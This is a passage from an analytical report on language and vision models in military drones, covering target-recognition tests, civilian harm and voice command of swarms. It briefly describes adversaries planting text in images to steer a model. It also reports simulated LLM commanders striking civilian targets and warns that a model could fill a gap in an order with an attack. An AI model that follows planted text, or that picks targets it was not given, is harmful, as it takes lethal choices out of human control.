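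Barkley and colleagues then set up a command test with five scenarios. In each, a VLM acting as a scout received pictures of three places and wrote a short report on each place. A second copy of the model, acting as the commander, received only the reports and chose where to send a single anti-tank drone. The right choice was always the place with a working tank. The other two places held a lorry and a destroyed tank.

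They ran the test twice. The first time, each model worked from its own scouting reports. The second time, all four commanders received the reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had written, which were accurate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also graded each commander's reasoning from 1 to 10.

| Commander | Right choices, own reports | Right choices, accurate reports | Reasoning grade, own / accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
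| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9.8 / 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9.8 / 10 |
| Gemma3-4B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.2 / 2.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3.4 / 9.8 |

Barkley and colleagues ran the test twice, once with the model's own reports and once with accurate ones, which separates errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Gemma3-12B chose badly with its own reports and perfectly with accurate ones, so they conclude that its reasoning was sound and its errors came from perception. Gemma3-4B failed even with accurate reports. In one scenario the reports described a working T-72 tank, but the model sent the drone elsewhere because of an "overturned M1A2 Abrams" that it had made up.

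The distinction is useful to engineers because a better camera or image encoder might fix poor sight but can't fix poor judgement. However, the two are harder to separate than the scores suggest. In one failure, Gemma3-12B listed a working T-64 as destroyed in its scouting report. As commander, it then chose the second location, although its written explanation was for attacking the third. The false report explains why the model overlooked the tank, but not why its choice and its explanation didn't match.

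### How much does 15 out of 15 prove?

A perfect score on a few trials is compatible with a fairly high error rate. Suppose a model's true error rate is *p*. Its chance of getting one clip right is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting *n* independent clips right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a result as too unlikely if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest error rate that a perfect run fails to rule out therefore satisfies

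(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all successful | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Qwen models' 15 correct rejections are thus consistent with an error rate of up to about 18 per cent. Their five correct command decisions are consistent with a rate of up to about 45 per cent. The true rates may be much lower. Small samples also weaken the evidence against the Gemma models. A commander choosing among the three places at random would get all five decisions wrong about 13 per cent of the time.

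The formula assumes that the test clips resemble what the drone will see in use, and adding more clips from the same game can't guarantee that. Using a game let Barkley and colleagues film burning tanks, which are scarce in public image collections. But game artists draw wrecks so that players recognise them at a glance. Real wrecks may be less obvious, and a tank that its crew abandoned when the fuel ran out looks intact.

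None of the 15 vehicles in the first test was a tank, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100 per cent. Barkley and colleagues did not ask the VLMs the same question about the real tanks, so the results don't show how many genuine targets the VLM would reject. An army would want to know that about a filter, as well as how many false targets it removes.

They also chose clips in which the detector had found something, because they wanted to test the second stage. That is reasonable for testing one component, but it leaves out the tanks that the detector misses and the empty scenes that make up most of a search. A model may report an object in an empty scene. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) used editing software to erase camouflaged objects, such as animals, from test pictures, then asked a model to find them. The model, whose training pictures had all contained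 such an object, still drew a box on 38 per cent of the pictures in one set, even though the prompt allowed it to answer that nothing was there. A 4-billion-parameter VLM that they trained on matched pictures with and without the object gave the right answer to both pictures in 80 to 91 per cent of pairs.

The command test was easier than it sounds. The prompt stated that an operational tank poses the greatest threat and that lorries and destroyed vehicles matter less, so the commander only had to match the reports to that ranking. The tank was also always in the first of the three places, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored five out of five. GPT-4o had the right answer in its grading instructions, so its high marks for correct choices add little to the counts of right and wrong choices, which don't depend on its grading.

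None of this tests the ability to judge an object's legal status, because the prompt settled that by stating that all the objects were hostile. The commander had no civilians to consider and no option to hold fire.

The most promising result is in telling wrecks from working vehicles. If a detector labels 80 wrecks and 20 working vehicles as tanks, attacking them all takes 100 drones. At Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates, the VLM would correctly identify all 20 working vehicles and mistake eight wrecks for working ones, reducing the number of drones needed to 28. Gemma3-12B would rule out every wreck but miss 12 working vehicles. These mistakes waste drones or leave working vehicles untouched, while a mistake about legal status can kill a civilian, so judging whether a vehicle still works is safer to automate first.

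The design also discarded movement, a useful clue, by showing the VLM only one frame. A vehicle that drives across a ten-second clip is not a wreck, and an ordinary tracker can detect that movement without a VLM.

### Naming vehicles in real photographs

Tests on photographs of real military vehicles, mostly with older models, show lower accuracy than tests on the game clips. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-stage method. A detector found anything it classified as a "vehicle", and one of 13 models then named it. One of the image sets shows eight classes of vehicle at distances of 1 to 5 km.

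At 1 km, the three best models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) named 64 to 74 per cent of the vehicles correctly, depending on the model and the prompt. They did almost as well at 2 km, but their accuracy fell to between 28 and 36 per cent at 3 to 5 km. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some of the loss at long range will remain, because a distant vehicle covers too few pixels to show the details that distinguish it.

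Those three models were also far too large for a drone. Asking a model to describe the vehicle's features before choosing a name from a list helped all three, raising GPT-4o from 69 to 74 per cent at 1 km. The same instruction lowered the score of Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model of the kind a drone could carry, from 57 to 52 per cent. In one thermal picture, describing the features led the system to correct "tank" to "armoured personnel carrier". In another picture, blurred by simulated rain, it led GPT-4o to confidently label a tank a boat, citing "the curved hull and the surrounding water".

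A model that compares pictures with phrases, rather than writing sentences, can sometimes be enough to name a vehicle. CLIP, a model of this kind, did badly in that study, but newer ones are much better. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, 2025) tested several on public photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. The original CLIP models named 31 to 35 per cent correctly. A newer one, whose image encoder has about 320 million parameters, reached 81 per cent without any training on these vehicles, and the largest reached 88.5 per cent. At 16 bits per parameter, the 320-million-parameter encoder takes up 0.64 GB, which easily fits on a drone's computer.

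Van Woerden and colleagues then covered parts of the pictures with artificial obstructions. The 320-million-parameter model lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy when six vertical bars hid 80 per cent of the picture, and 60 points when simulated rain hid the same share. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, such as a complete wheel or part of the turret, while scattered streaks interrupt every piece.

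Training only the final layer of one of the weaker models, with 16 photographs of each vehicle, raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Its average accuracy across all levels of snow barely changed, going from about 30 to 32 per cent. These snow figures are calculated from the researchers' measure of robustness, which is average accuracy in snow divided by accuracy on clear pictures. The researchers report that the model became less robust to snow, since this ratio fell from 54 to 36 per cent, but it fell because accuracy improved much more on clear pictures than in snow.

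Radar can produce images through cloud and in darkness, and researchers have begun to apply language models to those images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trained a model to caption radar images of military vehicles. The training captions described the type and qualities of each vehicle category, not details of the individual image, so a caption can sound more informative than a category label while carrying the same information.

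Disaster relief research provides supporting evidence on judging an object's state. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (Ung, Habault and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for counting intact, partly damaged and destroyed buildings in drone pictures. The most accurate method used a conventional vision model to find the buildings and a VLM to judge the damage, and it was more accurate than either kind of model alone. This supports the division of labour in the Carnegie Mellon tests, though a collapsed roof is easier to see from above than a disabled engine.

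### Camouflage, decoys and misleading text

Camouflage can prevent a detector from recognizing a vehicle even when it doesn't hide the vehicle. Another TNO study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), trained Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none camouflaged, and tested it on 303 close-up photographs of vehicles disguised with branches, netting or specially designed covers. Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible, but the detector often couldn't tell one type from another because the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them.

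Stein and colleagues then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The detector's average precision rose by 20.1 points on vehicles under branches and by 14.4 points on those under netting. The special covers were harder to imitate, and the gain was 4.4 points, achieved only after the researchers further trained one editing model on 14 pairs of pictures. As with SAM 3's labels, the large general-purpose models were used before any drone took off.

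VLMs also have trouble separating an object from a confusing background. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found this using patterns like the coloured dots in colour-blindness tests. These patterns are very different from a tank in a wood, so the result only suggests that VLMs may have similar trouble with real targets.

A decoy creates the opposite problem, since the camera has a clear view of a target that isn't real. Steckler describes inflatable weapons, plywood copies and fake bunkers in Ukraine. A VLM could in principle use the surroundings to judge whether a tank or gun is real. A 40-tonne vehicle should leave tracks in soft ground, and a working gun should have people and ammunition near it. But some of the best clues, such as a tank not moving for a week, can't be seen in a single frame.

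Steckler also recounts how US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A detector trained to recognise walking people has no class for a moving box. A VLM's broad knowledge is an advantage here because it might let the model recognise that the scene makes no sense, but the tests on military vehicles don't measure this ability.

VLMs can read, which gives them a weakness that closed-set detectors don't have. They can follow instructions that appear as text in an image, and some are much more vulnerable to this than others, according to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026). On a battlefield, the enemy controls part of what the camera sees, and therefore part of the model's input. Engineers can't solve this by making the model ignore writing, because "ambulance" on the side of a van or "children" on a school wall is evidence that an attack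 would be wrong. The model has to treat the words as a claim about the object and weigh them against the rest of the scene.

### Telling civilians from fighters

In August 2026, Steckler found that systems combining vision with language-based reasoning, which might separate combatants from noncombatants, were still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Many military recognition tests, by design, don't measure whether a system can identify valid targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes tests of detectors on military scenes, using only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". A bus and a tank both count as vehicles, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector can tell civilian objects from military ones.

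*SAMChat* (2025) comes a little closer. It collected 318 satellite images of air-defence missile sites and tested a small VLM partly on 100 civilian images, to see whether the model would call them military. But the civilian images came from areas around city centres, which look very different from a missile site. The test checks whether the model recognises the type of place, and it doesn't include a military post inside a town or a disused site where people now live.

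*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had language models make military decisions in a simulated conflict of 14 turns and counted their strikes on purely civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. The averages are uncertain and the models are old. The simulation used no images, so these strikes can't have come from errors in visual recognition, and a model that recognises civilians perfectly might still target them.

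It is better to compare a model with people, who also make serious mistakes, than with perfection. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed short films to 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024. The cadets played gunners protecting a patrol and had to decide whether to shoot a person who approached it. In one series of films, the person pulled out either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. Some films had labels imitating the output of vision software, and some of those labels were wrong.

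The study's statistical model estimates that when the actor wore a uniform and the label was wrong, cadets made the right decision 94 per cent of the time if the object was a rifle and 32 per cent if it was a camera. On blurred film, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. The cadets therefore usually shot the person with the camera. The paper's tables suggest they were too willing to shoot, although part of its discussion describes them as too hesitant.

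The labels had no significant effect, whether right or wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, and most remained confident in their own decisions even when those were wrong. With only 81 participants and 20-second films that some found slow, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It still suggests that a correct "camera" label may not stop a gunner from shooting if they have already mistaken the camera for a rifle.

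### Would reading the context prevent wrong strikes?

The case for VLMs begins with the mistakes armed forces already make without them. CNA, an American research organisation, has studied several thousand incidents of civilian harm, and its *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* uses that work to identify where AI could help prevent more. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce such harm, and blames the military's target-selection process.

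Checking a recent image might have caught the mistake that led to the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, internal US investigations suggest that the military identified the school as a base because of outdated data. If someone had obtained a recent image and asked a model about it, a report of a playground would have given planners a reason to stop.

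A VLM could plausibly also be used to recognise protective emblems. A red cross on a roof is visible and has a fixed meaning, so it is far easier to recognise in an image than intent is. Yet Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise emblems or aid workers. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a sign that machines could detect at several frequencies, because the people who launch a distant weapon may never see the emblem. A small trained detector could look for existing emblems or the proposed one. A VLM would help more with the logos of aid organisations, which are too numerous for any fixed list to cover fully.

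The case against VLMs is that a fluent explanation makes an unreliable answer more persuasive. The VLM that mistook a tank for a boat gave reasons that would sound sensible to anyone who hadn't seen the picture. Shoker and Dorsey warn in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that language models produce confident but wrong output and that developers rarely test them under the pressure of military work. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* adds that a machine's apparent authority can discourage people from questioning it. The Australian cadets showed the opposite tendency, but they saw one-word labels and had caught the software making mistakes.

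Evidence from actual operations doesn't settle the question. The Pentagon says that in an army exercise, an AI assistant and a map layer showing the civilian environment cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate. They describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested.

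Much depends on whether the VLM can only cancel attacks or can also authorise them. Suppose a detector would attack 100 vehicles, ten of them civilian lorries. If a VLM that can only cancel attacks recognises eight of the lorries and wrongly cancels nine attacks on military vehicles, two lorries are hit instead of ten, and nine military targets are missed. Even a mediocre model helps in this role, as long as people don't relax their own checks because of it. But if commanders trust the VLM enough to send drones where there are five times as many civilian lorries, at the same rate it will miss ten of the 50, and as many lorries will be hit as before.

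## What do language models change in how people command unmanned vehicles?

A language model lets a person give orders to several vehicles in ordinary words, including conditions that would be awkward to enter through a menu. This can reduce training and save time. It does much less to increase the number of vehicles one person can supervise, which depends mainly on how long each vehicle can work unattended.

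### Sticks, maps and crews

At least one trained person normally steers each military drone or robot boat by remote control for all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*. A first-person-view (FPV) pilot steers with two control sticks while watching the drone's video. For a longer flight, an operator places waypoints on a map and uses menus to set the height, speed and action at each one.

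An FPV strike team typically has three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards, according to Resilience Media. A better command interface could take over some of the pilot's and navigator's work, but somebody would still have to prepare each drone and protect the crew. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* argues that American commanders can't spare enough troops to fly drones one by one.

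An operator can command several drones at once without a language model. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) describes an Android app that Krishnan and Ting built in 2014, modeled on strategy video games. The operator tapped one or more drones on a map, then tapped a destination or pressed a button such as "hover" or "land". Voice control also predates today's language models. Strachan's *Team Players* describes a US Army research system called JUDI, which used statistical classifiers to work out from speech what a soldier wanted a robot to do. A language model therefore has to improve on a good map display or an older speech system, not just on a handheld controller with two sticks.

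Maps remain better than words for showing places. The duty officer in the harbour can draw a box around the water off the north jetty faster and more exactly than anyone could describe it. But few menus let the officer give an order like "follow the boat unless it heads for the beach, and in that case call me". Language models help most with orders like this, which contain exceptions, priorities and timing. A sensible interface would let the officer draw the box on a map and speak the condition.

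### From speech to a flight command

Suppose the officer says, "Drone two, search east of the jetty and stay off the beach." Turning this into flight takes six steps.

1. *Transcription.* Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. *Interpretation.* A language model works out which drone, task and places the officer means. The translator that Krishnan and Ting propose also receives the list of selected drones and the state of the map, so that a phrase like "the jetty" can refer to something definite.
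3. *Structured task.* The model fills in a form whose named fields ordinary software can read. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses JSON, a common text format for such forms, and leaves the assignment of drones to separate, conventional software.
4. *Check.* Conventional software tests the form against fixed rules. Drone two must exist and have enough battery, its route must avoid closed airspace, and this officer must have the authority to send it.
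5. *Read-back.* The system tells or shows the officer what it is about to do and waits for confirmation.
6. *Hand-over.* The autopilot receives the task and flies it.

One large model could do the first three steps together, but separate steps make mistakes easier to trace. Krishnan and Ting use the example order "follow the red sedan". If the drone does the wrong thing, the operator needs to know whether the language model misread the order, the vision software tracked the wrong car, or the planner sent the drone to the wrong place. Their design is a proposal with no measured results.

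The check in step four stops impossible and forbidden orders, but not a permissible order that nobody gave. If the speech software transcribes "drone five" as "drone nine", and both drones are ready to fly, the form passes every rule. Only an officer who pays attention to the read-back can catch this mistake.

A read-back works best when conventional software produces it from the completed form. Suppose the language model leaves the beach out of the form. If the same model then paraphrases the officer's sentence, it may well mention the beach, and the officer will confirm a task that doesn't include it. A map drawn from the form would show a search area with no closed zone, so the officer could see the omission.

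### Working through an order about Line Bravo

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has published examples of orders that it wants software to understand. One example, quoted by Breaking Defense, tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery" and stay put until they get new orders, unless a threat crosses a boundary called "Line Bravo". The order leaves many details unspecified, even though it sounds clear.

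| Field | What the order supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Nothing | Which ones, unless the operator has already selected them |
| Task | Hold position | Whether to hover, circle or land, and how far a vehicle may drift |
| Priority | Conserve battery | Whether saving power matters more than an exact position or a working camera |
| Duration | Until the next order | What to do if the battery runs low first |
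| Trigger | A threat crosses Line Bravo | What counts as a threat, and in which direction it must cross |
| Response | Nothing | Whether to report, follow, withdraw or attack |

The first two instructions conflict for a quadrotor because hovering uses a lot of power. Landing would save the battery, but the camera might not have a view of Line Bravo from the ground. A soldier with the same order would probably know why the position mattered and choose accordingly.

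The empty response field is the most dangerous gap. Read literally, the order says only that the waiting ends when there is a crossing. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. If a model filled this one with "attack", it would produce a complete, valid task from an order that never mentioned attacking. That could also turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one under the Pentagon's directive, since software would then select the target. The officer may not realise that the order left this choice to the software.

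The word "threat" also makes target identification part of the command interface. In the Carnegie Mellon command test, the prompt specified which objects were hostile and how dangerous each kind was. Here, someone has to define the word beforehand, for example by limiting it to vehicles that a person has already marked as hostile on the map.

Engineers can reduce the danger by making "report and wait" the default response and requiring an explicit instruction for anything involving force. They can also have the system ask about missing fields, though an officer under fire won't tolerate six questions per order. In a good read-back, the system states how it has filled the gaps that affect what the vehicles will do: "Drones one to four will land where they are and keep their cameras on. If a vehicle crosses Line Bravo heading south, they will report it and stay put. At 25 per cent battery they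 will fly home."

At an ordinary speaking pace, that takes about 15 seconds to hear, while the original order takes 6 seconds to speak. Showing part of it on a map would be quicker, but the officer would then have to look at a screen, which voice control was supposed to avoid.

### Noise, accents and stress

Even a low error rate per word affects many orders. If speech software gets each word right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it transcribes a whole order of *n* words correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. The Line Bravo order has 15 words in DIU's wording, so at 98 per cent accuracy per word, about a quarter of such orders would contain at least one mistake. At 90 per cent, about four in five would.

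Many of these mistakes are harmless, though losing the word "unless" would be much worse than losing "and". A language model can repair some of them. If the transcript reads "lion Bravo" and the map shows a Line Bravo, the model can easily infer what the speaker meant. An older system with a fixed list of phrases would probably reject the order. But the model can also turn a garbled order into a plausible wrong one, whereas a rejection at least makes the speaker repeat the order.

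Published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens in the field. *Dependable Voice Command* tested the path from speech to task separately from the drones, using degraded sound and speakers from different cultural backgrounds, and found that it produced tasks reliably. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026), however, lists noise and signal distortion as significant problems. It also finds that most systems using language models still depend heavily on cloud computing and have mainly been tested in simulation or controlled settings.

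An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for people with some accents. Suppose ten soldiers use a system that misinterprets 5 per cent of orders overall. The rate could be 2 per cent for nine of them and 32 per cent for the tenth. That soldier would have good reason to stop using it. For this reason, the US Naval Research Laboratory has studied how pronunciation varies between accents and dialects, according to Strachan.

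Stress is harder to study than noise, because a laboratory can add recorded gunfire to a sentence but can't easily reproduce the voice of someone who is exhausted and frightened. People under stress also leave out words, correct themselves halfway through, or shout to somebody else while the microphone is on. Breaking Defense reports that the company Primordial has demonstrated voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators and reporters. These demonstrations are better evidence than a simulation, but they don't give an error rate for combat.

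*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports that when one written instruction started a search by several drones, they found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7 per cent). The figure covers the whole mission, so it doesn't show whether a failure came from a misunderstood instruction or from a drone that flew past the incident without detecting it. The researchers still plan to measure planning time, workload and error detection with human users. Error detection matters most for a read-back, because a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable if operators catch nearly all the mistakes but dangerous if they confirm without listening.

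### The Orchestrator Prize Challenge

The largest public attempt to turn such interfaces into military equipment began on 13 January 2026, when DIU, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for vehicles of many types. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted people to give orders in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

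NextGen Defense adds that companies had to supply only software, which had to work with existing vehicles after little modification and stay within limits set by the operator. In theory, a soldier or sailor with no special training could then command a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground robots.

Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. DIU planned a six-month contest with five phases, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. It would include a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and a company that failed one could not continue. Later phases included "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so the command interface would eventually carry orders for a complete attack.

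The most demanding requirement in DIU's guidance is that the software work with intermittent communications. The guidance says it may eventually have to run without the cloud. It must also show operators realistically what they can reach and what the vehicles are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control".

A control interface can easily give an operator a false impression of what the drones are doing. Krishnan and Ting's 2014 app could not detect a crashed drone and left its last reported position on the map indefinitely, so an operator might have kept sending it orders. A fluent voice interface could make such a false impression more convincing. An operator who hears "holding position" from a model on the tablet may assume that the drones have stopped, when the tablet has only interpreted the command.

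A safe display therefore has to show whether the tablet has interpreted an order, the vehicle has received it, or the vehicle is carrying it out. The 2014 app already did part of this by numbering each radio message and having the receiver acknowledge it, so both ends could detect lost messages. These checks don't require a language model, and they are still necessary however good the model is.

The challenge has not yet produced public evidence that any of this works. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for the Department of Defense) announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results once the challenge is complete. The announcement did not name winners or give error rates or the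 number of vehicles per operator.

### Can an AI company limit its part to translation?

OpenAI joined the challenge as a partner of two defence companies that the Pentagon selected. Its models would only translate a commander's voice into digital instructions, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). The models would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting.

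The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that some defence officials wanted all competitors to limit generative AI to translating commands, rather than let it control how drones behave. SpaceX and its AI company xAI, which the Pentagon also selected, were reportedly working together on the whole project.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, after its proposal had succeeded. Records show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of Bloomberg's reporting. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing" and has not confirmed that the review was the reason.

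Anthropic entered a drone swarm contest but was not selected, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Its bid proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, without autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. One person familiar with the bid said Anthropic thought the work stayed within its limits because a human could still monitor and stop the system.

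A person can stop a drone only while it can receive the order, and DIU expects communications to fail at times. The argument therefore holds if a drone that loses contact must abandon its attack or may continue only against a target that a person chose, but not if it may keep selecting targets by itself.

OpenAI's limit also depends on the form that the translator fills in. If the form accepts only a target number that a person has selected on the map, translation stays separate from targeting. But if it accepts "attack any threat beyond Line Bravo", the translator has to interpret "threat", and its interpretation helps determine what the drones hit, even if the company keeps its model away from the weapons.

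### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people work with robots call this number fan-out. A simple estimate uses two times. *I* is how long a person spends on one vehicle each time it needs attention, and *U* is how long the vehicle can then work acceptably unattended. The number of vehicles is

*N* = (*U* + *I*) / *I*

Suppose giving an order through menus takes 60 seconds, while speaking it and confirming the read-back takes 30.

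| Time a vehicle works unattended | Vehicles per person, menus | Vehicles per person, voice |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a hand-flown FPV drone | 1 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 31 | 61 |

Halving the time each order takes can almost double the number of vehicles one operator can command, but only if the vehicles already work well alone. If a drone needs constant steering, a faster way to give orders doesn't change that number. When vehicles can work unattended for 5 minutes instead of 30 seconds, the number rises more than fivefold with voice control and fourfold with menus. Autonomy therefore sets the range of how many vehicles an operator can command, and language affects where in that range the operator falls.

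Older drone swarm projects did not need today's language models. In a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, teams from military academies fought aerial battles of 25 drones against 25. The drones used autonomous tactics that cadets had designed, according to I-Connect007's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities*. A later DARPA programme, OFFSET, aimed for swarms of 250 vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *DARPA’s Latest Drone Swarm Sprint Focuses on Virtual Environments*. But the size of a swarm doesn't show how many vehicles each person controls, because a whole team may be watching it. Some early swarms also did little. For example, the Navy's dozen or so robot boats performed only very simple manoeuvres, according to Defense One.

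Orders to groups raise the ratio further, since one sentence can cover five boats as easily as one. But tapping five icons does nearly the same, and in both cases the vehicles need software to carry out the order safely. When an operator used the 2014 app to send several drones to one point, they all headed for the same coordinates and would have collided, so Krishnan and Ting gave each drone a small random offset as a stopgap. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge test in January 2026, one operator designated the targets for a formation of four drones, and the software worked out the rest.

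The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that vehicles need attention one at a time. If five drones each find a possible target at the same moment, and checking each one carefully takes a minute, the fifth waits four minutes. Approving targets may also become the main limit. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, one person can supervise at most 11 drones, however quickly they can give orders. A voice interface doesn't reduce the time needed to check the picture, and an army that wants each person to supervise more drones will be tempted to shorten the check in some other way or skip it.

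Ratios also look better when they count only the operator. Suppose one person commands eight drones, two technicians prepare them and two guards protect the site. That makes five people for eight drones, or 1.6 drones per person. This is still a large improvement on three to six people for one drone, but four of the five people don't give orders.

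## Can a language model plan a mission for a group of vehicles?

A language model can turn a loosely worded goal into tasks and limits for a group of vehicles, and revise them when something unforeseen happens. Conventional software is still the safer choice for deciding which vehicle does what, because it can find the best plan and guarantee that the plan follows every programmed rule. One company has demonstrated planning by large models on real vehicles. Published accounts of drone groups in Ukraine describe simpler arrangements, in which people choose the targets.

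### What planning software could already do

Planning for a group combines several older problems. *Route search* finds the path across a map with the lowest total penalty. The software can divide the map into squares, give each square a penalty, and keep extending whichever path has the lowest total so far until one reaches the destination. *Scheduling* sets the order and timing of jobs, so that no drone has to fly while its battery is charging. *Task assignment* decides which vehicle does which job.

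Suppose the harbour rescue service now has three drones, based at different points along the coast, and wants to check three stretches for storm damage. The table shows how many minutes each drone would need to fly to each stretch, survey it and return.

| | North beach | Sea wall | South cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 12 | 18 | 34 |
| Drone B | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| Drone C | 40 | 28 | 40 |

An obvious method is to assign the shortest flight first. That sends A to the north beach (12 minutes), then C to the sea wall (28), and leaves B with the south cliffs (46), for a total of 86 minutes in the air. With three drones there are only six plans, so it is easy to check whether another is better.

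| Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Total flying time | Last drone lands after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North beach | Sea wall | South cliffs | 84 min | 40 min |
| North beach | South cliffs | Sea wall | 86 min | 46 min |
| Sea wall | North beach | South cliffs | 72 min | 40 min |
| Sea wall | South cliffs | North beach | 104 min | 46 min |
| South cliffs | North beach | Sea wall | 76 min | 34 min |
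| South cliffs | Sea wall | North beach | 106 min | 40 min |

The best assignment totals 72 minutes. It gives A a slightly longer job so that B, which is badly placed for everything else, can take the north beach.

In general, let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost of sending vehicle *i* to task *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends it there and 0 if not. The software then solves

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every task *j*, and Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every vehicle *i*

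The first condition gives every task exactly one vehicle, and the second stops the plan from sending one vehicle to two places. Listing all the plans soon becomes impossible as vehicles are added, since there are 3.6 million plans for ten vehicles and about 2.4 billion billion for 20. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the best plan without listing them all.

Engineers can add more rules. If drone C has an old battery that lasts only 35 minutes, it can take only the sea wall. This rule excludes four of the six plans, and the best remaining total is 76 minutes. Problems are much harder to solve exactly when each vehicle makes several stops or vehicles have to wait for one another, so software often looks for a good plan it can find in time instead of the best one.

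Armed forces already use software of this general kind. In June 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. One operator told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that "pretty simple AI software" divided a sector among the drones.

Ukraine has gone further and uses group control at the front. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each one only for the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, double its cargo deliveries within a month, though more drones, better weather or practice could account for part of that increase. Nothing in the ministry's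 description requires a language model.

### From a loose goal to tasks and limits

The duty officer would probably give an order like "check the coast for storm damage, quick as you can, and don't push the old drone." The solver, the program that works out the best assignment, can't use this until somebody translates it into costs and conditions.

"Quick as you can" means the solver should minimise the time until the last drone lands, rather than total flying time. The 72-minute plan involves the least flying, but its last drone lands after 40 minutes. The 76-minute plan finishes after 34 minutes, so it fits the order better. A language model can choose what to minimise from the wording of the order and tell the officer how it interpreted the phrase.

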